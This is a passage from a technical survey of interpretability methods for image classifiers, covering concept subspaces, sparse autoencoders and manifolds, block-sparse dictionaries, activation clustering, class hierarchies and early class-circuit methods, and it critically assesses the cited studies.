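$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_c^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w_c \rVert^2}$$

where $w_c^\perp$ is the part of the class's weight vector that lies outside all the concepts. Completeness therefore describes the weights and may differ from the concepts' share of the logit or from the accuracy they preserve. In the three-unit example it is only 1 − 9/11 = 0.18, although the two concepts supply 6 of the 9 points.

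Vielhaben and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classes, including zebra, in a ResNet-50 with newer, more accurate weights. The table shows what each method needed to reach a completeness of 0.5.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| Principal components | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

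A random subspace of 212 dimensions in this 2,048-unit layer would have a completeness of about 0.1, so the clusters find directions that matter to the class. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that subspace clustering needs 30 times fewer concepts than principal components. But it needs more dimensions in total, so its advantage is that it groups the directions into a few sets that a person can inspect.

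The groups seem more informative than those of other methods. In a further test, Vielhaben and colleagues masked the image regions assigned to each concept, starting with the most relevant. With principal components, accuracy fell after the first concept and then levelled off, because a single component covered nearly the whole object. With subspace clustering, accuracy kept falling, faster than with k-means or ACE. In one photograph of a police van, the concepts were roughly the windows and livery, the livery alone, the blue lights, a building and the tyres. The remainder covered mainly the background and lowered the logit.

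Completeness also depends on the network, so a few subspaces can describe a class well in one network and poorly in another, even when both have the same architecture. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", completeness was 0.89 in a ResNet-50 with the original weights, 0.84 in a Swin transformer, and 0.49 in the ResNet-50 with newer weights. Averaged over the ten classes, thirty concepts in the newer ResNet-50 covered less of the class weights than three did in the original.

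Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that MCD's concepts can be hard for people to understand. Their version, HU-MCD, builds concepts from image segments produced by SAM, a separate segmentation model. The average number of segments per image sets the number of clusters for a class, and they keep clusters with more than 50 segments. They report completeness for each of ten ImageNet classes and compare the explanations with those of ACE and MCD in a study with human participants. Segments with clear outlines are easier to recognise, but the outlines come from SAM, so a concept such as "wheel" may owe its neat boundary to SAM rather than to the classifier.

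### Capture, tiling and dilution

Both versions of MCD explain output classes, but they find their subspaces by assigning each vector or segment to a single cluster. The activations for an image patch that shows legs and grass may instead be the sum of two contributions. If only the first two lines in the earlier example correspond to real concepts, (8, 2) is the sum of (4, 0) and (4, 2) and lies on neither line. Subspace clustering would have to assign it to one of them or add a third line. SAEs can represent such sums, but each of their atoms is a single direction.

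In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how SAEs represent concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week. They distinguished three outcomes. In capture, a small group of atoms spans the subspace containing the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point on it. In tiling, each atom represents one small region of the manifold. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which several atoms fire at each point, different points share some of their atoms, and the whole group is much larger than the subspace requires.

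The sparsity constraint can encourage tiling. An SAE that represents a circle by capture needs two active atoms for most points. If it instead tiles the circle with twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart, it can represent any point with only one active atom. No point is more than 15 degrees from an atom, so the error is at most 26 percent of the point's length.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition under which capture succeeds. Suppose the manifold lies in a subspace of $k$ dimensions and the dictionary contains $k$ atoms that span it. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary. If the reconstruction error is small and

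$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}$$

then those $k$ atoms alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of the same order. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so every pair of atoms must be more than about 70 degrees apart.

The threshold comes from analyzing a greedy search, which first picks the atom that has the largest dot product with the activation vector. Suppose the vector is a weighted sum of $k$ atoms of length 1, and the largest weight is $a$. The atom with that weight has a dot product of at least $a(1 - (k-1)\mu)$ with the vector, because each of the other $k-1$ atoms can cancel at most $a\mu$. An atom outside these $k$ has a dot product of at most $ak\mu$. The first bound is larger exactly when $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, and the search then picks one of the $k$ atoms. It subtracts the vector's projection onto the span of the chosen atoms and repeats the step on the remainder.

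The theorem assumes the right group exists and does not show that training would create one. It also concerns this ideal search, while a real SAE computes its latents in one step with a trained encoder. The search can use negative coefficients, which ordinary SAE latents cannot have. With non-negative latents, two atoms can represent only points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three atoms. But among any three directions in a plane, at least two have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more between them, which breaks the condition for $k = 2$. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary SAE that captures such a circle.

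To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and line segments. Each example was a sum of points from four shapes. They trained top-k SAEs with 512 atoms on two million examples and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. For each shape, they chose as many atoms as its subspace had dimensions and measured how much of the shape's variance those atoms reconstructed.

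This score peaked with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more, the representation became diluted. However, the four shapes in a typical example span about ten dimensions on average, so four latents cannot fully capture them. The test may also have been easier than a real layer, because its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and could all fit in the layer without superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it.

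### Regrouping the atoms

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many atoms, an engineer can try to put the group back together. Comparing the atoms' directions is unreliable because atoms that represent different parts of one manifold may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead record which latents are active on each input and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnetism:

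$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i m_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 otherwise, and $m_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. After accounting for the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce positive couplings, since the whole group fires together, while clean tiling should produce negative ones and dilution should produce both. A clustering algorithm groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, and in the synthetic test these groups recovered the original shapes.

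Bhalla and colleagues then examined Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096 units in the layer they chose. They trained five SAE designs on its activations and measured how well small groups of atoms reconstructed nine continuous concepts. Reconstruction kept improving as they added atoms well beyond the number of dimensions each concept needed, so the SAEs had diluted the concepts. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others followed the decade.

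Regrouping partly worked in the language model. In a comparison using three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings and simple co-activation rates separated the concepts clearly, but the cosines between atoms did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call this a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

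The model appears to use some of these manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from one day's average towards the next day's, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. But they found these paths with principal components, so the experiment does not test whether the regrouped atoms can control the model.

All these concepts are continuous, and none is an output class of an image classifier. The results may still apply to a class that varies in pose or lighting. If they do, a latent that fires on only some zebras may cover only part of a zebra manifold.

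### Selecting atoms in blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the autoencoder so that it selects groups of atoms together. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ atoms. For each block $g$, the encoder computes a vector $z_g$ of $b$ numbers, which may be negative. In two of the three designs, the featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest vectors and adds up their contributions:

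$$\hat{h} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected blocks and $D_g$ holds the atoms of block $g$. Selection depends only on the length of $z_g$, because rotating the atoms within a block and adjusting $z_g$ to match leaves the block's contribution unchanged. One block of two atoms could represent the zebra headings. The length of $z_g$ would show whether a zebra is present, and its angle would give the heading.

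The Grassmannian design also makes the atoms in each block perpendicular to each other and uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding, while the vanilla design imposes neither constraint. The third design, Group Lasso, penalises the total length of the block vectors instead of fixing how many blocks are active.

In a synthetic test with 128 known factors, half of them single directions and half curved shapes, one block reconstructed 93 to 97 percent of a factor's variance on average, while one atom of a top-k SAE reconstructed about 53 percent. Unlike the test by Bhalla and colleagues, this one involved real superposition, since the factors needed at least 192 dimensions and the layer had 128. But the block design had a built-in advantage, because the data followed its assumptions and no single atom could have reconstructed a circle.

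Real activations have no known factors, so Fel, Jacobs and colleagues compared description lengths on DINOv3. They counted the bits needed to send which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Sending which blocks are active takes fewer bits than sending which individual atoms are active. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks of four atoms takes about 81 bits, while choosing 32 of the same 16,384 atoms individually takes about 330.

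At the error level that left DINOv3's classification accuracy almost unchanged, the Grassmannian design gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four atoms, and it beat single atoms at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. For the vanilla design, the best block size ranged from one to three, so blocks gave no advantage in some settings. The differences near the best size were small, and the researchers trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number.

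They also report that the average concept has two to four dimensions by stable rank, even when blocks have room for sixteen. Stable rank, however, gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. By effective rank, which they also report, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with sixteen atoms used about ten dimensions. MCD's concepts had 44 dimensions on average, though in a different network. One likely reason for the higher number is that MCD assigns each vector to one subspace, which must then also represent whatever else appears at that location.

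The clearest example of a recovered manifold comes from InceptionV1. Earlier work had found units in this network that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations, and individual SAE atoms also respond to only some orientations. A single block of sixteen atoms responded to all of them. As the researchers rotated a synthetic curve, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. A component that repeated once per full turn accounted for about 59 percent of the variance, a second that repeated twice for 18 percent, and a third that repeated three times for 12 percent. The second component is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by half a turn, which may explain why some curve units respond to both. When the researchers replaced everything but the first component with noise of equal strength, the second and third almost vanished, so the block did not create them.

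One test in DINOv3 used renderings of twelve objects under a moving artificial sun. The length of one block's vector followed the brightness of the scene, and another block tracked the shadows, regardless of the object. A second test set the contribution of a "pretzel" block in SDXL, an image generator, to different values during generation and produced different pretzels. This shows that the block's value affects the output, although the evidence consists of example images. Like the curve experiment, these tests concern continuous concepts.

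### Blocks as class detectors

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also tested blocks on ImageNet classes, again using DINOv3. For each class, they found the block that best detected it and compared its F1 score with that of the best single SAE atom. The blocks scored higher at every sparsity level, and the gap grew with block size. However, the researchers used the class labels to fit a direction inside each block, while an SAE atom has only one direction. A block of four atoms is therefore partly a small linear probe, and larger blocks give that probe more dimensions to fit.

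Linear probes that used all the blocks classified images better than probes on the raw activations, which probes on ordinary SAE codes have rarely done. On two other tasks, labelling image regions and estimating depth, the blocks did no better than the raw activations. DINOv3 learned without labels and has no class logits, so these tests measure only how easily a class can be decoded. A fairer comparison between the two kinds of dictionary would let the SAE combine as many atoms per class as a block contains.

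## Clusters of activations and the hierarchy of classes

Blocks and subspaces suit properties that vary continuously, such as the direction a zebra faces. Other differences within a class are discrete: a patch of a zebra photograph may show a leg, an ear or some grass, with few cases in between. Clustering methods look for such groups in the activations without using labels. When applied to many classes at once, they can also show whether the activations for zebras are closer to those for horses than to those for buses, which would suggest that the network arranges its classes in a hierarchy.

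### Grouping the parts of one class

K-means starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns every activation vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) applied k-means to activations from VGG-16, one vehicle class at a time. They collected the activation vectors at individual locations of the feature maps and rescaled each to length 1. They began with as many clusters as the layer had filters, then merged similar ones.

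For cars, the clusters corresponded to parts such as wheels and windows. The researchers roughly estimated that the patches looked alike within about 70 percent of the clusters, compared with about 30 percent for single filters. They also used the clusters to detect points that people had marked on cars. Average precision, which reaches 1 when a detector ranks every true location above every false one, was 0.45 for the best cluster per point, 0.38 for the best single filter and 0.58 for a classifier trained on the marked points.

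Some clusters showed the background instead, such as sky for aeroplanes and railway tracks for trains. Like the concept dictionaries fitted to one class, these clusters mix features specific to the class with features that merely occur alongside it. K-means also returns as many clusters as the engineer asks for, even if the activations don't form separate groups.

### Peaks and saddles in the density of activations

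Density-peak clustering can find that there is only one cluster. It treats the activations as a landscape whose height at each vector is the local density:

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\, r_i^d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of vectors, $r_i$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $\omega_d r_i^d$ is the volume of a ball with that radius. The dimension $d$ is the number of directions in which the data spread locally, and is usually far smaller than the number of units.

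A vector is a peak if it has a higher density than its $k$ nearest neighbours and is not among the neighbours of any denser vector. Every other vector joins the peak of its nearest denser neighbour. Where two peaks meet, the densest vector on the border is the saddle, like the pass between two mountains. Chance fluctuations also produce small peaks, so the method merges a peak with its neighbour unless

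$$\log \rho_{\text{peak}} - \log \rho_{\text{saddle}} \ge 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $Z$ sets the required confidence. With $k = 30$ and $Z = 1$, for example, a peak has to be about twice as dense as the saddle.

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) applied this method to ResNet-152. They used 300 images from each of 300 ImageNet classes (90,000 in total) and looked at the labels only afterwards, to see what the peaks contained.

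| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large ones, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two large ones, one mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts |
| 145 | First smaller groups, such as spiders, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | More groups, such as birds, insects, ships and buildings, and some single classes |
| 152 | About one per class |

The early layers remove a grouping by brightness, which does not help with classification, and later layers build a more useful grouping into animals and artefacts. The separation between these two groups was far from complete. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, reached only 0.22. If the two groups were equal in size, about 73 percent of the images would be in the correct group.

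At the output, the heights of the saddles between peaks still reflected which classes are related. Doimo and colleagues joined the peaks into a tree, starting with those that had the highest saddles between them. Mammals formed one branch and other animals another, and similar dog breeds were close together. Full neural collapse would remove this hierarchy because it makes all classes equally distant from each other.

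Neighbourhood overlap measures the same process using class labels. It is the share of an image's 30 nearest activation vectors that come from the same class. The average was 0.10 at layer 142, already well above the 0.003 or so expected from random neighbours, and 0.72 near the output. Doimo and colleagues compare this jump to nucleation, in which ordered clusters suddenly appear in a liquid.

Probe error, by contrast, falls at almost every step through a similar network. The two measures can disagree because a probe can give no weight to directions unrelated to the class, while distance depends on every direction. Suppose images of zebras differ from other images by 1 along one direction, with almost no noise there, and all images vary with a variance of 1 in each of 100 other directions. A probe can separate the zebras perfectly. But the average squared distance between two images is 200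 within a group and 201 between groups, so an image's nearest neighbours are close to random. The jump after layer 142 therefore shows where class differences start to dominate the distances, and the network may have first computed those differences many layers earlier.

The architecture may also contribute, because the resolution of the feature maps halves right after layer 142. Earlier changes in resolution also reshuffled the neighbours but didn't bring images of the same class together. All six ResNet and VGG networks tested had a late jump on ImageNet. When Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 instead, the change was smoother, perhaps because those datasets have only ten classes and little hierarchy.

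*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a thesis written in 2022, extended the analysis to other designs. In a vision transformer, the peaks developed in a similar order but more gradually, and appeared by the middle of the network. In Image GPT, a transformer that learned to generate images without labels, the peaks did not correspond to ImageNet classes, but images of the same class were still close neighbours in the middle layers. Training on labels may be what turns classes into separate peaks, while some of the closeness within a class comes from the images themselves.

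### Describing a decision as a path through clusters

Tracing how an image reaches its final class requires clusters from more than one layer. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on several layers and describe each decision by the sequence of clusters that the image's activations fall into. If the activations are nearest to cluster centres 2, 5 and 1 in three successive layers, the image's path is 2→5→1.

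They first tried this on a small network that distinguishes cats from dogs, after adding a red patch to most cat photographs and a blue patch to most dog photographs. The network had learned to rely on the patches, since its accuracy fell from 96.5 to 54 percent when their colours were random. With two or three clusters in each of four layers, three paths covered almost all of 10,000 images. One path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed dogs. At least 50 of the 52 cats on this path had blue patches, so the path matched patch colour more closely than animal.

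To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the network's answer from the path alone. The table gives the share of answers the forest predicted correctly for a network that sorts celebrity portraits into five classes, such as blond hair and bald.

| Clusters used | Answers predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71 |
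| Earlier layers only | 78 |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81 |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88 |
| All layers, 15 clusters in the final layer | 90 |

Like a probe's accuracy, these scores show that the answer can be decoded from the path, but not that the network uses the clusters. In the cat-and-dog network, the final layer is the output layer. If that is also true here, the final layer's clusters are a coarse copy of the answer, and the 78 percent from the earlier layers is more informative.

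Path agreement measures stability as the share of layers in which an image stays in the same cluster after a small change. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left path agreement at 97 percent or more. At 0.25 it was 90 percent, and above 0.5 it fell below 40 percent, while accuracy fell only to 73 percent. Shifting the portraits by up to 5 percent of their width and height lowered path agreement to 81 percent and accuracy from 100 to 91 percent.

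Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret a drop in agreement as an early warning that the network's representation is becoming unreliable. But a tiny change in activations can alter the path of an image near the border between two clusters, even if the change makes no difference to the network. Some of the instability may therefore come from k-means.

Larger networks need many paths. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the final one, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 occurred, but the 1,000 most common covered 47 percent of the images. If each of the 1,000 classes had a single path of its own, 1,000 paths would have covered all the images.

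Among the portraits that the network classified as blond, one path contained mostly darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, and another contained platinum hair against plain black or white backgrounds. The two paths differed only in the first layer used, so the network seems to merge these groups in later layers.

### Clusters within a class

The labels do not directly require a network to distinguish two kinds of blond portrait. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021, *Intraclass clustering*) tested whether networks still form clusters within a class, and whether networks with clearer clusters classify better. They trained more than 500 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying eight settings such as learning rate and depth. Some of these networks learned from only the 20 superclass labels of CIFAR-100, so orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips were all labeled as flowers.

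One measure scores how well each unit separates a hidden class from the rest of its superclass:

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{orchids}} - \mu_{\text{other flowers}}}{\sigma_{\text{orchids}} + \sigma_{\text{other flowers}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values before ReLU. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer averaged the 30 highest scores for each hidden class, then took the median over the classes.

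Networks with higher scores tended to do better on test images. The researchers measured this with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged 0.71 across comparisons that varied one setting at a time, so the score put roughly 86 percent of pairs of networks in the right order. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, reached at most 0.47. Using only the best unit for each hidden class gave 0.69, which suggests that single units contain much of this structure.

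Three other measures gave similar results. Two don't need hidden classes and compare the spread within a class with the spread over the whole dataset. All four measures tended to rise with depth, but the two based on spread fell sharply in the last hidden layer, where classes start to collapse. These results fit the earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which smaller clusters remained after classes were merged, and show that such clusters also exist in the layers below.

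The link between sharper clusters and higher accuracy remains a correlation. Data augmentation, for example, might improve accuracy and sharpen the clusters for separate reasons. A direct test would be to merge the clusters inside a trained network and check whether its accuracy on new images falls.

### Superclasses before classes

The simplest evidence of a hierarchy between classes comes from a network's mistakes. A confusion matrix counts how often the network mistakes each class for every other. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) reordered the rows and columns of such matrices for ImageNet networks to put similar classes next to each other. More than 98 percent of the errors then fell inside two blocks, one for natural objects such as animals and plants, and one for artefacts. If the errors had been spread evenly,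 only about half would have fallen inside these blocks. Each block contained smaller blocks, although the networks had received no information about the hierarchy.

Confusions describe only a network's output. Alsallakh and colleagues also examined the layers and report that early layers can separate large groups of classes after a few passes through the training data, while later layers take much longer to separate individual classes.

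Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, confirm that networks learn superclasses first, but they do not confirm that early layers are responsible. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific and the source of ImageNet's classes, to divide the 1,000 classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. They then counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group. Grouping makes any network look more accurate because some wrong answers fall in the right group by chance, so they also made three random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

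ResNet-50 reached 95 percent of its best accuracy on the superclasses after 6 passes through the training data, compared with 64 for the random groups. Its final accuracy was 79 percent on classes, 97.7 percent on superclasses and 87.6 percent on random groups. Three other image classifiers also learned superclasses early, as did a language model fine-tuned to classify text.

At each of several stages of training, linear probes on higher layers identified superclasses better than probes on lower ones. So although networks learn general distinctions earlier in training, those distinctions still depend on the whole stack of layers.

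Malashin and colleagues then compared the distances between classes in the activations with their distances in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, reached 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Neural collapse would produce such a decline. A half-trained classifier might therefore show more of the class hierarchy than the finished one.

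The exact correlation deserves some caution because the way the data was processed may have strengthened the apparent hierarchy. Distances between the raw activations did not show the growing separation between classes that the researchers expected, so they first applied UMAP, which maps the data to fewer dimensions while trying to preserve each point's neighbours.

### Latents that represent groups of classes

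If a network arranges its classes in a tree, some SAE latents might represent whole branches. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained 40 SAEs on ImageNet photographs, one on the class token of each layer of DINOv2. Each SAE had 12,288 latents. For each latent, they took the set $C$ of classes on which it fires and found $h$, the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Two numbers then describe the latent:

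$$\text{height} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \text{dist}(c, h), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

Here $\text{dist}(c, h)$ is the number of steps from class $c$ up to category $h$, and $L(h)$ is the set of ImageNet classes in $h$. Height measures how general the category is, and coverage measures how much of it the latent responds to.

One latent at layer 24 fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies a category of 59 classes. Coverage is sensitive to single exceptions. If a latent fired on all 59 bird classes and one shark, coverage would fall sharply because the smallest category containing them all would also include other vertebrates.

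At layer 36, 90 latents fired on more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including latents for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. These 90 make up only 0.7 percent of the dictionary, and some of the categories are small, such as whales, which have just two classes in ImageNet. Olson and colleagues did not include an untrained SAE, which would help show how many such latents arise by chance.

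In their discussion, they also say that early layers align more strongly with the hierarchy, but their results support stronger alignment in later layers. Latents with high coverage became more common in later layers, and in the early layers the class token carried so little information that linear probes could not classify images from it.

DINOv2 learned without class labels, so this kind of structure can form without classification training. For the same reason, the latents cannot show how a network chooses between classes.

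### Is the tree found or assumed?

Olson and colleagues compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an existing tree of classes. Other methods build a hierarchy into the dictionary, which makes it harder to tell whether the network itself had one.

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) assumes the most, because it starts from a complete class tree. Each atom is the difference between the vector for a category and the vector for its parent. The vector for a cat is then a sum along one path:

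$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}})$$

Every term on the right cancels except $a_{\text{cat}}$, so the sum would also be exact in a tree that put cats under vehicles. Such a dictionary may still be useful for classification, but the exact sum is not evidence that the network organises its classes this way.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) fix the form of the tree but let training choose its contents. A latent can fire only when its parent fires, and the method periodically moves unused latents to other parents. They designed it for language models after noticing that the usual test for a parent checks only whether it is active whenever the child is, so a latent that fires on almost everything passes as the parent of almost any other. In GPT-2, an older language model, a latent for times such as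 "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired weakly on those words too.

They therefore add a second condition, that the parent's and the child's atoms both point towards the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction with a linear probe. More pairs met both conditions in the Tree SAE than in the other designs tested. This comparison favours the Tree SAE, because its training enforces the first condition and encourages the second. Even so, its tree contained pairs that failed the second condition.

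A matching-pursuit SAE selects atoms one at a time, without arranging them in a tree. It replaces the usual one-step encoder with a greedy search, like the one in the earlier analysis of capture, that subtracts each atom's contribution before choosing the next. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presents this design for layers in which concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap.

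Suppose the four atoms are animal (1, 0, 0, 0), zebra (0, 1, 0, 0), horse (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and running (0, 0, 0, 1). A running zebra might produce the vector (2, 1, 0, 0.5), whose dot products with the atoms are 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Keeping the three largest at once would select animal, zebra and horse. Matching pursuit selects animal and then zebra, which leaves (0, 0, 0, 0.5), so it selects running third. A trained encoder could avoid selecting horse in this example, but avoiding such mistakes becomes harder when there are more atoms than units.

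On artificial data with a known tree, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relations within and between levels better than other designs, including a Matryoshka SAE. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa and colleagues trained one directly on images of handwritten digits. The first atoms it selected tended to look like whole digits, and later ones like pen strokes. But the method always removes the largest component it can find, so it would tend to go from large contributions to small ones even in data without a hierarchy.

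In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs on images. For designs without an explicit tree, they linked two latents if one was usually active whenever the other was, and removed latents with too many links. They built these graphs from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000. The table shows five of the designs, fitted to CLIP.

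| SAE | What the design imposes | Latents in the graph | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | No hierarchy | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Good reconstruction from smaller dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Good reconstruction with fewer active latents | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | One atom at a time | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | A fixed tree with two levels | 6,137 | 0 |

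H-SAE had the largest graph because its design puts every latent in the tree, but its child latents were usually no more specific than their parents. The plain top-k SAE has no built-in tree, but its child latents were mostly more specific than their parents, and latents with the same parent responded to similar images. CLIP's activations therefore seem to contain some hierarchy that an SAE can find without being designed to.

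The matching-pursuit SAE had an empty graph because subtracting one atom's contribution makes a similar atom less likely to fire. A test based on latents firing together cannot detect a hierarchy in such a code, even if the activations contain one. Absorption distorted the other graphs. Grandien and colleagues found a milder form of absorption, in which the parent still fires but weakens as the child becomes stronger.

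The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had the deepest graph. It placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under one latent, although they look quite different and nothing in the SAE's training links them. But CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word "pool". This branch probably comes from CLIP, though it reflects the English language more than what the photographs show.

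## Circuits that carry the decision about one class

Dictionaries, subspaces and clusters describe the activations in a layer, but not which parts of the network produce the decision. A class circuit is a set of parts, usually spread over all layers, that is enough to make the decision about one class. To test it, an engineer ablates everything else and checks whether the network still gives the same answers. Because the search for a circuit intervenes on the network, it gives more direct evidence of what the network uses than a probe or a cluster does. The result still depends on what the method counts as a part, what it replaces the ablated parts with and which images it tests.

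### Nodes and edges

A node circuit is a set of units or larger components, and an edge circuit is a set of connections between them. Edges are easiest to define in a transformer, where each token's vector is a running total called the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Each component takes this total as input and adds its own output to it. The input to any component is therefore a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and each term in that sum corresponds to an edge.

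Suppose an early attention head detects stripes, and two later MLP blocks use its output, one to recognise zebras and the other to recognise flags. An edge circuit for the zebra class can keep the head's contribution to the zebra block and ablate its contribution to the flag block, while a node circuit has to keep or remove the whole head.

The toy layer that separates zebras, horses and buses shows why the choice of test images matters. If the three classes are equally common, replacing all four units with their averages gives fixed logits of 3 for zebra, 3.5 for horse and 3 for bus. A circuit with no nodes therefore classifies every image as a horse, and it would be 100 percent accurate on a test that used only horse images.

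A zebra circuit without the light unit is a less extreme case. As before, it misclassifies brightly lit horses as zebras, and testing it only on zebra images would never reveal the error.

### Early methods

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the part of a convolutional network that matters for a single image. They gave every filter a gate $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that multiplies its output, and searched for the gates that minimise

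$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f_\lambda(x)\big) + \gamma \sum_i \lambda_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's ordinary output and $f_\lambda(x)$ is its output with the gates in place. The first term preserves the prediction, and the second closes as many gates as possible. In VGG-16, this made it possible to do without about 87 percent of the network and keep the prediction. The remaining paths differed between classes, but each one belonged to a single image, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) accordingly lists the method among local explanations.

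A path can preserve the prediction and still have little to do with how the network reached it. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 on some image, and unit B computes $\max(0, 1 - 2A)$, which is 0. Removing A raises B to 1. If both units have the same weight for the class, the logit is unchanged, but the path now runs through B, which was inactive when the intact network classified the image.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this happens in practice. They wrote a pruning algorithm designed to find such paths in VGG-16. When it kept a tenth of the units, about 69 percent of those had been inactive in the intact network, compared with about 8 percent for the gates of Wang, Su and colleagues when every gate started at 1.

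Khakzar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing units by their contribution to the output. One version of their method estimates this contribution as the activation times the gradient, so an inactive unit always scores zero. This excludes the artificial paths, but also units whose inactivity is informative, such as units in collapsed networks that activate for every class except zebra. Comparing each unit's activation with its average, rather than with zero, would allow such units to be selected.

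In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) looked for one path per class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They kept all the early layers but only 10 percent of the filters in the last six convolutional layers, ranking the filters by their average activation on the class times the gradient of the class logit. Without retraining, the reduced networks accepted 98.6 percent of the images of their own class and 11.0 percent of the images of other classes.

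The second number still allows many false positives. Of 1,000 test images, 100 belong to the class and 900 do not. A reduced network would correctly accept about 99 of the 100 and wrongly accept about 99 of the 900, so about half of its positive answers would be wrong. Still, the test includes the other classes, which many later tests do not.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, learned a gate $\mu$ between 0 and 1 for every filter, separately for each class, and kept the filters whose gates ended above 0.5. For a filter with feature map $r$, the loss contains

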